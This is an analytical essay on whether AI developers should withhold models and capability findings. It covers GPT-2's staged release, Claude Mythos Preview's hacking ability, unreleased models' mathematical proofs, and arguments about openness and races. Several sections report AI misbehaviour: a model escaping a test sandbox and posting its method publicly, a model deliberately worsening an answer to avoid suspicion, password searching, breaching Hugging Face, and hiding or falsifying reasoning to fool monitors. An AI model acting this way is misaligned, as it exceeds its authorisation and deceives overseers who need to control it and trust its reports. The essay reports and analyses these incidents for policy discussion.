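| A research version of Claude, November 2026 | Computer code proving the Riemann hypothesis | No |

### Papers without models, and a model without its method

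Google and DeepMind published papers on Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM without releasing the models. Other developers could still follow the Chinchilla paper's recommendations on model size and data without running Chinchilla. But readers could check only what the papers contained. Epoch AI had to reconstruct Chinchilla's loss values from a chart, and nobody outside Google could test PaLM further to see how sharp its apparent jumps in performance were.

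OpenAI did the reverse with GPT-4. It sold access to the model and published its exam results, but its report omitted the model's architecture and size, the hardware, the training compute, the data and the training method. OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of large models, without saying how much each counted. It planned to give more details to third parties who could advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

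Both reasons justify some omissions better than others. A full description of the training method could have helped a competitor build a similar model. The total training compute would have helped much less, and outsiders needed it to relate GPT-4's scores to its scale.

### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI had tried to separate publication from release four years earlier. In February 2019 it published a paper on GPT-2 and released a small version, but withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter model because it feared people would use it to generate convincing fake news. In May it switched to a staged release of larger and larger versions over several months. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recounts that the full model came out in November, after the feared harms had not appeared.

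This is weak evidence about whether the delay did any good. The fears may have been exaggerated, or the extra months may have helped people prepare. Other groups had also built similar models by then, so OpenAI was no longer withholding much. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release wasn't particularly useful because GPT-2 was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a precedent.

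The decisions to publish and to release affect each other. Withholding a model delays the spread of an ability only until someone else builds an equivalent, and publishing the method shortens that delay. A developer that wants to slow that spread therefore has to consider what its paper explains as well as who gets the weights.

For the next few years, most companies tested their models, added safeguards and released them rather than following OpenAI's example. OpenAI offered GPT-3 as a service, which let it keep the weights private and cut off users who broke its rules.

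### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not make generally available. According to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*, this was the first major language model since GPT-2 whose developer had delayed general release for fear of harm to society.

Anthropic was worried about hacking. It reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in the security-focused system OpenBSD had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to that machine. The search that found it took 1,000 runs and about $20,000 of compute. Mythos Preview was also far better than earlier models at turning a flaw into a working attack. In a test on the part of Firefox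 that runs JavaScript, it succeeded in 72% of attempts, while Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, succeeded in less than 1%.

The Firefox figure overstates what an attacker could have done. Anthropic tested only one of the browser's several layers of defence, and most successes used the same two flaws, which Firefox's developers had since fixed. Without those two flaws, Mythos Preview generally succeeded only partially. Outsiders also couldn't check most of the thousands of flaws, because 99% were still unpatched and publishing the details would have helped attackers. But Anthropic could point to specific flaws that the software's maintainers had confirmed and fixed, whereas OpenAI had offered mainly a worry about GPT-2. The Decoder adds that Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, had independently described a sudden improvement in AI-generated security reports, which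 only months before had been obviously wrong or low quality.

Anthropic gave about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software access to Mythos Preview, so that defenders could fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Eleven of them, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, worked directly with Anthropic in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. It planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model before making models as capable as Mythos Preview broadly available, but it set no date.

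The plan was a purposeful delay, which is easier to defend than indefinite secrecy. Its success depends on how fast the partners patch their software and how soon another developer catches up. It also means Anthropic decides which companies get to defend themselves first.

Anthropic published a great deal about the model while withholding it. The system card described how earlier versions had misbehaved inside the company. In one test, researchers asked a version to try to break out of a secure environment and send a message to Sam Bowman, a safety researcher. Bowman got the email, but the model had also posted details of its method on public websites, which nobody had asked it to do. In another case, a version came across an answer by a forbidden method and then made its own answer less accurate to avoid suspicion. In a third case, a version searched for passwords to messaging and code-storage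 services.

Anthropic found that the final version did such things less often than Opus 4.6 and judged it, on almost every measure, the best-behaved model it had released. It also warned that a model this capable can do more damage when it misbehaves. Without Anthropic's account, people outside the company would probably never have heard about these incidents. But Anthropic chose which ones to describe, and the public couldn't look for others without access to the model.

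Anthropic continued to use Mythos Preview for its own research. Willison (2026) notes in his blog that by the end of July the company had spent $100,000 on tokens for a project that used the model to look for weaknesses in cryptography.

### Mathematics from models the public can't use

Mathematical proofs are an unusual kind of evidence about unreleased models, because people can check a proof without ever having used the model that produced it. OpenAI and Anthropic both made use of this in 2026.

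In February, OpenAI ran an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research problems that eleven mathematicians took from their own unpublished work. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* reports that OpenAI first claimed six solutions, then withdrew one. In May, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the unit-distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to problems whose main result nobody had made progress on for at least ten years. These came from an early version of Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released.

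Then, on 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow and is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million reward. Later that month it said that an internal model had solved more than 100 other open problems, but did not say which ones. Mathematicians complained that they couldn't assess the claim.

OpenAI published the work on 6 October. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the 722 manuscripts belong to 372 families of related results, and that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. Many of the proofs came with versions in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the others might contain errors. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* added summaries of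 the model's reasoning for ten results, estimates of the compute used and statistics on the number of problems attempted. OpenAI did not publish the prompts or name the model, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI said it was working to release the model but gave no date.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The best-known result came from Anthropic. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician there, posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, and posted it as 17 million lines of Lean code with a four-page note.

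A day later, the people who maintain Lean and its main library of mathematics, Mathlib, declared full confidence in the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four checks:

1. Experts had already examined Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis and found that it says what it should.
2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
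3. Two independent programs confirmed that the theorem proved in the code is exactly the one stated in Mathlib.
4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted every step.

The first and third checks matter because Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but not that the statement correctly expresses the famous problem. The fourth guards against a fault in any one checker. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory. The communities ran the checkers on a plain export of the proof, so hidden code in Alpöge's files could not have interfered.

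Anyone with a large enough computer can check the proof by following the instructions in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). Sutherland's own check took less than four minutes on 64 processor threads. Readers can therefore be confident in the proof without trusting Anthropic, but they have to trust METR to be confident in its estimate of AI's contribution.

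The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, still listed the problem as unsolved on the day of the announcement. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years after publication, and general acceptance by mathematicians. The delay comes from these rules, not from a known flaw in the proof. Mathematicians don't yet understand the argument. When Alpöge asked Claude to write it out in words, Claude produced more than 250,000 pages that he called unreadable.

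### What the proofs reveal and what they hide

A correct proof of a long-open problem shows that someone, or some combination of people and software, could solve it. In one respect it is better evidence than a high benchmark score, because the model can't have memorised a solution that nobody had found. Michaelov and colleagues are sceptical of research on closed models, but this is the one kind of capability claim for which they accept a closed model as evidence.

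The proofs are much less informative about how often the model succeeds. OpenAI published 372 families of results from about 4,000 problems, but that 9% isn't a success rate, because one family can cover several problems and, as IBTimes Australia reports, OpenAI published only the results it considered significant. The model may also have solved the easier problems far more often than the famous ones. For the ten August results, Willison points out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it tried without success.

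First Proof gives a better idea of the success rate because outsiders chose the problems and fixed the list in advance, so the failures are visible. But ten problems are very few. If they were a random sample of similar problems, five successes would be compatible with a true success rate from about 19% to 81%.

It is also hard to determine how much compute and money the results took. OpenAI says that the average result in October took as much compute as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. This excludes failed attempts. If the model had spent three hours on each of the 4,000 problems, it would have averaged about 32 hours per family of results. The August figure is ambiguous too. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that the tokens needed to solve "these problems" would cost roughly $2,000 in total. Read literally,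 this means about $200 per problem, but Willison took it to mean $2,000 for each.

Readers know least about the human contribution. Lean checks a proof regardless of who produced it, so its verification of the Riemann proof doesn't show how much Claude could have done alone. Alpöge had wanted to solve the problem since childhood and had prepared for years. In his account, summarised in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting and found a substitute for a technique that does not work for whole numbers. He says Claude then worked out a crucial part of the argument and "far outpaced me" near the end. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* notes that he has not published his prompts or compute budget. He also did not say which version of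 Claude he used, though Axios later identified it as an unreleased research version.

Anthropic gave a fuller account of an earlier result, a new lower bound that an unreleased Claude found while working on the Riemann hypothesis. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had asked the model to attempt the hypothesis itself. It tried 650 ideas, and none worked. He told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed each other's work. Sumner mostly sent encouragement. The two sessions produced 31 million tokens of output, which would cost about $3,900 at the price Anthropic set for Mythos Preview. Readers can tell from this account that the model did nearly all the mathematics, that it failed many times first, and roughly what the result cost, but they have no such information about the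 much more important proof.

A published paper may not match the verified code released with it. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean code for the Navier–Stokes problem did not match the argument in its paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. A mathematician who studied the paper would then have been reading an argument that no computer had checked.

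In October, OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of modern physics, exists in the required sense, but it has published neither the proof nor the model it used. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company is keeping the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee first wants to be convinced that the proof is correct. This is a sensible precaution against publishing a mistake, but the claim is no evidence of what the model can do until the proof is public.

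### The case for keeping the strongest models internal

GPT-2 and Mythos Preview were supposed to be temporary exceptions, but by November 2026, some people at the leading companies wanted to stop releasing frontier models altogether. The Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) described debates at OpenAI and Anthropic about reserving future models for internal use. Mills's sources also discussed whether to train new models at all.

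The case for keeping them internal rests on three premises:

1. A model with fewer users is less likely to be misused.
2. The developer can contain the model inside the company.
3. Outsiders lose little if they can't use it.

The decision to keep Mythos Preview from the public is well supported, at least for hacking. Understanding AI cites a Bloomberg report that a hacker used Claude, a public product, to steal millions of taxpayer and voter records from the Mexican government. Mythos Preview would have been a far better tool for this. Withholding it also prevents accidents. Coding assistants often run on the user's computer, and some have deleted all of a user's files by mistake. A model that can break into other machines could do much more damage.

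Withholding a model doesn't eliminate these risks, because an employee could misuse it or a thief could steal the weights. Withholding also leaves most defenders without the tool, which is why Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations instead of keeping it internal. And the protection lasts only until another developer releases something similar. The premise therefore supports delaying release much better than withholding a model indefinitely.

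### Containing a model inside the company

The second premise is much weaker, and the best evidence against it comes from the developers. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that two models OpenAI was testing in the summer of 2026 broke out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests. None of these incidents required a member of the public to misuse a released model.

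Mills's sources say the companies' newest models are difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch dangerous plans, but the sources say the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version to satisfy the people monitoring them. They also say reinforcement learning makes the problem worse, because a more capable model finds more ways to get a high score by breaking the rules.

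More than two dozen people spoke to Mills, so the concern is probably not limited to a few. But they are anonymous, and readers don't know how many have worked with the models directly or how often the behaviour occurs. A test designed to provoke an escape also gives little indication of how often a model would attempt one in ordinary work. The report is good evidence that many employees are worried, but weaker evidence that the models are uncontrollable. The sources disagreed about whether the problem can be fixed.

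The premise is easier to defend as a comparison. A model is probably easier to contain before release than after, though that doesn't mean it is contained well enough. A developer can watch a model on its own computers, restrict what it has access to and switch it off. The developer has less control over how customers use a service, and none over copies of weights that people have downloaded.

In late September 2026, for example, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in keeping to the scope of its task and authorisation, and in how it reported its work to the user. She described a trade-off with laziness, the tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, but a model that persists when it meets obstacles may be more likely to bypass those it should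 respect.

Keeping such a model from customers protects them, but the developer's own staff face the same problem if they use it. The stakes may be higher for internal use, because staff may give the model access to the company's code, its computing clusters and the training of the next model, which is far more than a customer gives it when asking for help with a spreadsheet.

Apollo Research, one of the invited testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, had raised this concern in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). The report argued that companies would be using the most capable systems internally well before anyone outside knew about them, while most rules and safety tests applied to releases. It was particularly worried about models that automate AI research. A model with goals its developer did not intend could use that role to weaken the company's monitoring or influence the training of its successors,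 and research might move too fast for staff to notice. Apollo recommended that companies test models before internal use as well as before release, limit who can use them and for what, and tell a few outsiders, including governments, what they are doing. In 2025 much of this was a forecast. The incidents of 2026 show that models can cause harm outside the company before release, but they don't confirm the report's worst scenario, since none involved a model secretly shaping its successor.

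An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models. Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to allow time for better security. Because Anthropic sells access to its models, it has an obvious interest in arguing against internal-only models, but its argument also implies restrictions on the tools that are speeding up its research. OpenAI's spokesperson gave a narrower reply, saying that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases.

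If internal use is itself dangerous, the developer can either restrict it or not train the model. Some of Mills's sources favour stopping training. That would avoid the problem of containment, but if only one company stopped, the others could continue.

### What outsiders lose

Mathematicians have objected strongly to the third premise. After OpenAI's announcements in September, nine prominent researchers formed the independent Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), which accepts no payment from AI companies. OpenAI had approached some of them about joining a board of its own. More than 600 people answered the group's survey on how companies should release mathematical results. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), AGMAI begins by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. For companies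 that do so anyway, the group recommends publishing results promptly and disclosing the model, the prompts and the compute, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.

According to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*, AGMAI's reason is that the practice could create a two-tier system in which companies outpace everyone else and mathematicians lose touch with their subject. A graduate student might spend three years on a problem that a company's model, which the student has no way to use, solves in an afternoon. The Association for Human Mathematics, a professional body whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, went further and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

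OpenAI replied that it needs to evaluate its internal models on mathematics and science to develop better tools for those fields. This is a fair reason to run the tests, since a developer that avoided difficult problems would know less about its own model, but it doesn't explain why the company should choose the problems alone. With First Proof, outsiders set the problems and OpenAI ran the model. This produced better evidence about the model and gave mathematicians some say in how OpenAI used it.

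One proposal in the Axios report is for companies to keep the most capable models to themselves and offer outside access through products for business, science and mathematics. A hospital could get an analysis, or a mathematician a proof, without being able to ask the model for a cyberattack. This would preserve many of the benefits for outsiders. But customers could use the model only for purposes the developer had thought of and approved, and independent researchers would find it harder to study the model's faults.

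### A widening gap

Even if a company could contain its models perfectly, keeping them internal would widen the capability gap between a few companies and everyone else. Apollo Research treated this as a danger in its own right, because a company with far better AI than anyone else could gain economic or political power without outsiders noticing in time to respond. That remains speculative, but a milder effect is already happening in research, where METR estimates that Anthropic's models are speeding up the work that produces its next ones. A company that keeps its best model internal gives up revenue from selling it but may still use it to get further ahead.

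The gap in knowledge grows too. In METR's study, Anthropic's released models showed outsiders most of its acceleration, because the unreleased ones were only months ahead. But the same delay hides more when progress is faster. A model six months ahead of the public ones is about 7 points better on Anthropic's capability index when progress is about 15 points a year, and about 14 points better at the later rate of 29. If companies stopped releasing their best models, the delay would grow, and public tests would reveal less and less about the frontier.

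Politicians have started to respond. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, as saying after the Axios report that the public deserved to hear directly from the employees raising the alarm. He and his colleagues had learned of the problem from anonymous sources in a news story, which is a poor basis for deciding whether anyone should train these models.

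The objection is weaker as an argument for releasing every model. For hacking, the gap is partly deliberate, since Project Glasswing works only if the partners have a better model than attackers do. Releasing the model to everyone would give a small software company the same access as Apple, but it would also give criminals that access. Giving more defenders access would be a better remedy, although each additional organisation makes a leak or misuse more likely.

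The case for wider access is stronger in mathematics, because a proof of an old conjecture is unlikely to help anyone carry out an attack. But a model that proves theorems may also find security flaws. In June, Scientific American reported on guidelines in which mathematicians, computer scientists and historians called for more equal conditions for universities and companies. Access limited to mathematical work could partly achieve this, if the restrictions hold.

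A developer can also narrow the gap in knowledge without releasing the model. It could report its test results, how many problems it tried and how often the model exceeded its instructions. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview reported some of this. How much more a developer should publish depends on whether the findings would help competitors build a similar model before they help everyone else prepare for one.

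## Should capability findings be published? The argument premise by premise

Whether to publish a capability finding depends partly on what readers learn from it. A finding may be a measurement of how capable a model is, a method for making one more capable, a forecast about models that nobody has trained yet, or an explanation of what caused an ability or a change in the pace of progress.

| Kind | Example | What a competitor gains | What everyone else gains |
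|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Claude Mythos Preview's 72% success rate in the Firefox test | Knowledge of what is possible | Knowledge of what to prepare for |
| Method | Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter | A better model for the same money | Little, unless they train models |
| Forecast | OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's coding success | Help in deciding whether a larger run is worth the cost | Time to prepare |
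| Explanation | METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of Anthropic's acceleration | Possibly the method | A way to judge whether a trend will last |

One paper often contains several of these. A scaling law forecasts the loss of a larger model, for example, but a developer can also use it to decide how to allocate compute.

People who want developers to withhold capability findings argue roughly as follows:

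1. Publishing a finding makes other developers' models more capable sooner.
2. Sooner is worse, because safety research has less time to catch up.
3. Some findings also help people who want to do harm.
4. These harms are greater than the benefits of sharing.

### How long does a secret last?

If competitors would soon make the same discovery, publishing it does little to speed them up. The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024, but kept the training method secret and hid the model's full reasoning from users. A little over four months later, on 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 with its weights and a paper explaining how it had trained the model. DeepSeek reported that R1 solved 79.8% of the problems on AIME 2024, compared with 79.2% for the finished version of o1.

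R1 is good evidence that a training method is hard to keep secret. It is weaker evidence that publication makes no difference, because OpenAI's charts for o1 had already shown that reinforcement learning on written reasoning worked at scale, which was the most useful fact. A research team with ten ideas and the budget to test two would learn a lot from that. DeepSeek may not have needed the hint, since it had published work on reinforcement learning for mathematics seven months before o1-preview. OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of training on its models' outputs. If it did, releasing the models helped DeepSeek, regardless of what OpenAI published about them.

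Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed ones on its capabilities index. For instance, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, scored 151.6, which Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. Stewart adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in hacking.

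These figures depend on which tests are used. Since R1's release, the gap on Epoch AI's index has been three to seven months, according to the newsletter Interconnects, which warns that the index tests coding with a simple set of tools instead of the ones the models were trained to use. A comparison across 17 benchmarks found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers of open-weight models may have tuned them to the public tests, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

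A lag measures how long competitors take to match a result, possibly by a different method. It starts when the closed model comes out, although its developer may have a better one in-house. Even so, secrecy seems to gain a leading developer months rather than years. Publishing a method could save a competitor at most the time it would otherwise need to catch up, and probably much less, because the competitor still has to train the model.

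In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue that researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, rather than publish because someone else soon will. If every researcher publishes for that reason, everyone publishes, even when they would all have been better off waiting. This argument is persuasive when the few companies at the frontier might follow the same policy, but less so when a company such as DeepSeek is close behind and willing to publish its methods.

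Published scores for a released model give competitors almost nothing new, because they can test the model themselves. Scores for an unreleased model can show them that a goal is within reach and help them raise money to pursue it. The claim that publication speeds up competitors is therefore true of methods and of some measurements. Publishing methods speeds them up by months at most, and nobody has measured the speedup from publishing scores.

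### Is sooner worse?

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought openness would probably speed up the development of very advanced AI and leave less time to learn how to control it. Safety researchers already share most of their work, so they would gain less from extra openness than other AI researchers. But he expected the speedup to be modest, and faster progress would also bring benefits sooner, which matters to people alive now.

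He was more concerned that openness would make the race closer. Suppose a developer has a working system and needs six more months to make it safe. With a nine-month lead, it can finish that work and still be three months ahead. With a four-month lead, it falls two months behind a competitor that skips the work. A safe system might also be slower or less capable than an unsafe one, and only a developer with a comfortable lead can accept that disadvantage. The more companies are near the front, the more likely it is that one of them will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

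On the other hand, a closer race makes it less likely that one company controls the technology and its benefits. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI. A lead also improves safety only if the company uses it to do so, as Anthropic did when it delayed a pretraining run to improve security. A company can just as easily use a lead to get further ahead.

Secrecy can make a race more dangerous too, because a developer that can't see its rivals' progress may cut corners to catch up with one that is actually behind. In one formal model of a race between two developers, keeping capabilities private is more dangerous than disclosing them unless a little more investment greatly improves the chance of winning. Bostrom's concern is therefore strongest if a small lead in AI turns out to be worth a great deal.

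Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, made a detailed case for sharing capability findings in 2023. The centre's evaluation team, which later became METR, was deciding how much to publish about its tests of language models. Christiano argued that sharing information about what existing models can and can't do reduces the risk from AI, even if it also speeds up progress. He was particularly interested in language-model agents, and wanted to share test tasks, results, descriptions of strengths and weaknesses, and the small improvements in agent design that are hard to separate from the results. His argument did not cover methods for training larger models.

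Part of his case was about timing. Companies were spending billions on larger models and comparatively little on agents, so he expected a burst of easy progress once they focused on agents. Making some of that progress early would leave less for later. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow it by half a day later. He also thought a later day was worth about two early ones for technical safety research, because researchers would have more dangerous systems to study, and worth even more for policy. On these estimates, the half day gained later would make up for the lost day in technical safety research and be a net gain for policy.

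The other part of the argument was that people who build language models already have a good sense of what the models can do. Officials, security staff and most other researchers don't, so a published test result changes their behaviour more than that of the companies moving fastest. Cautious developers also benefit, since a company that underestimates its own model may protect it poorly. Christiano's estimate, which he called a wild guess, was that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times as large as the harm from faster progress.

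Most of the criticism was about agents. Christiano considered them a relatively safe way to build powerful AI because they worked in steps that people could read and check. One critic expected developers to train agents mainly by reinforcement learning on whole tasks, which would make the agents' reasoning harder to check, but still thought sharing information about capabilities was good on balance. Another critic pointed out that giving up time now to gain time later makes sense only if the next big improvement doesn't cause a catastrophe.

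The critics were largely right about agents. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, and some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic say their newest models sometimes hide their reasoning. The argument about timing is also weaker now. Agents are no longer neglected, so there is less easy progress to use up early. And if AI is already doubling the pace of research at one company, the valuable later days may already be here, and losing one to gain half a day next year would not be worthwhile.

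Christiano's argument about who learns from measurements doesn't depend on any of this, and it has held up much better, as METR's study shows. Anthropic's staff already knew that the company was moving faster, and competitors could see most of the acceleration in its released models, but METR's estimate was news to much of the public. The argument is weakest when the measurement is a surprising result from an unreleased model, because competitors can also learn from it.

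### Who gains more, attackers or defenders?

Shevlane and Dafoe start with what each side would know without the publication. The people who benefit most are in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Who these people are depends on what the researcher publishes. An insight helps strong research groups that had narrowly missed it, code helps less skilled groups, and trained weights help people who can't afford to train a model.

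Publication can still be worthwhile if it helps defenders more than attackers. That depends on whether a fix exists and how easily it can reach everyone who needs it.

| Published knowledge | What defenders can do with it |
|---|---|
| A flaw in software | Often fix it within weeks and update every copy over the internet |
| A way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key | Replace the locks, building by building |
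| How to make a dangerous virus | Develop a vaccine, though some viruses, such as HIV, still have none |
| How to enrich uranium | Almost nothing, since no adequate protection against a nuclear bomb exists |

AI researchers who favoured openness had borrowed many of their arguments from computer security, where defenders are better placed than in other fields. Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI was different because misuse of it often exploits how people deal with each other. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone, and no software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Programs that detect AI-generated material help only partly. Someone who has a detector can use it to select the fake news articles that get past it, and researchers found that those articles were harder to detect than the rest. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded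 that a significant share of AI publications would do more harm than good to security.

They noted that they considered only deliberate misuse and left out every benefit of publication other than security, so a paper that slightly helps attackers could still be worth publishing. Their conclusion also relied on AI that imitates people. Much of the concern in 2026 is about models that find flaws in software, so the problem is again closer to computer security. Publishing a flaw does little harm once it has been fixed, but there is no equivalent fix for a method of training models to find flaws faster. Defenders can use the method too, but they have to keep repairing whatever it finds.

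For most capability findings, the concern about misuse is weak. A criminal gang can't use a better way to divide a $100 million training budget between model size and data. That finding would help other AI companies and a few governments, so it belongs with the arguments about competition. The concern about misuse is much stronger for techniques that get more out of a model people already have. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly treats some research on assessing dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but warns that methods for drawing out more of those capabilities could be sensitive to share.

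### What secrecy costs

One drawback is that people have to take important claims on trust, such as METR's estimate of how much AI contributed to Anthropic's acceleration. The problem also affects ordinary users. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses a model for diagnosis and needs to know how confident it is in its answer. Most ways of estimating this use the probabilities the model gives to possible answers, which a service that returns only text doesn't provide. Asking the model to state its confidence is no substitute, because what it writes may not match those probabilities. A developer could test how often its model's confident diagnoses are right and publish the result without revealing much to competitors about how it trained the model.

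Secrecy also leaves outside safety researchers working with weaker models. Even the best open-weight model is months behind, and many researchers use something much older. OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning. An outsider testing a weaker model may therefore conclude that reading its reasoning is enough to catch bad behaviour, when this is no longer true at the frontier. Some safety researchers have also put themselves at a disadvantage by not discussing ideas that might speed up AI. One of them worried in 2023 that this had left colleagues unprepared for autonomous agents, which people working on capabilities discussed freely.

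Withholding findings may do the most harm to public decisions. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies signed safety commitments. In many such commitments, the developer promises to take certain precautions if a model reaches a certain level of capability. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, points out that commitments of this kind rely on accurate evaluations. If the results are secret, outsiders can't tell whether a company's model has reached the level that triggers the promise. Readers of Anthropic's public risk report in August 2026, for example, couldn't see how close the company thought it was to its threshold.

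Governments would need this information even if they wanted less publication. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that high-risk organisations submit their results to an official reviewer before publishing them. American law already treats nuclear weapons designs as classified by default and lets the government block publication of some patent applications. But the paper acknowledges that researchers have no strong basis for predicting how changes in AI development will affect what models can do. A reviewer would need such predictions to judge which results are dangerous, and the companies hold the best evidence for making them.

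These harms are real, but they don't apply equally to every finding. Outsiders can judge whether a company has kept a promise without knowing how it trained the model. The argument that the harms outweigh the benefits is therefore much more plausible for methods than for measurements and forecasts. Explanations are harder to classify, because they vary in how much they reveal. Saying that a larger training set caused an improvement gives competitors only a general idea, but explaining how the company built the set may give them the method.

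### Can outsiders tell why a company keeps a secret?

OpenAI said in its 2018 Charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing and make sharing research on safety, policy and standards more important. Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it generally doesn't publish its work on improving capabilities because it doesn't want to speed up progress. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, has suggested that the industry's culture of open publication may need to end.

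These policies deserve some credit. OpenAI announced its position before it had a commercially important language model, and Anthropic's distinction between capability methods and safety research matches the stronger part of the case for withholding. But both policies also became more profitable as the companies grew. OpenAI's Charter gave safety and security as reasons for publishing less, and five years later its GPT-4 report also cited competition.

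Readers can infer little about a company's motives from its redactions, and McCandlish gave both safety and commercial reasons for Anthropic's. Decisions where safety and profit conflict are more informative. Anthropic says it had trained the first version of Claude by spring 2022 but used it for safety research instead of offering it to the public. Anthropic probably gave up a head start over ChatGPT by doing this, which makes the safety motive more credible. OpenAI published its loss figures even though it expected them to help competitors. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview described embarrassing behaviour that a company interested only in sales would have had reason to hide.

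OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-4's training compute is harder to explain as a safety measure, since that figure would have revealed little about how to build the model. Publishing doesn't prove good intentions either, because it can help a company recruit. Bostrom notes that talented researchers prefer employers that let them publish, since publishing builds their reputation.

Outsiders could judge companies' motives better if companies kept a record of what they withheld. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns that an exception for dangerous information may become "a cover for selective opacity". It proposes that a committee of the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and at least one outside expert decide each case. A public log would state that a restriction exists, give the basic reason and name the committee members. If most entries concerned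 embarrassing results, readers would have grounds for suspicion. The proposal is weaker when the subject is proprietary, because a company can then replace the outside expert with its own safety team, though stronger claims still require a named external reviewer.

It also matters who controls the final text. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes giving the developer a limited time to correct errors and request redactions, while the evaluators keep editorial control. Anthropic would then have had to persuade METR that each redaction was necessary, which would at least have separated the redactions METR considered justified from the rest.

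### Chinchilla, chain of thought and biology

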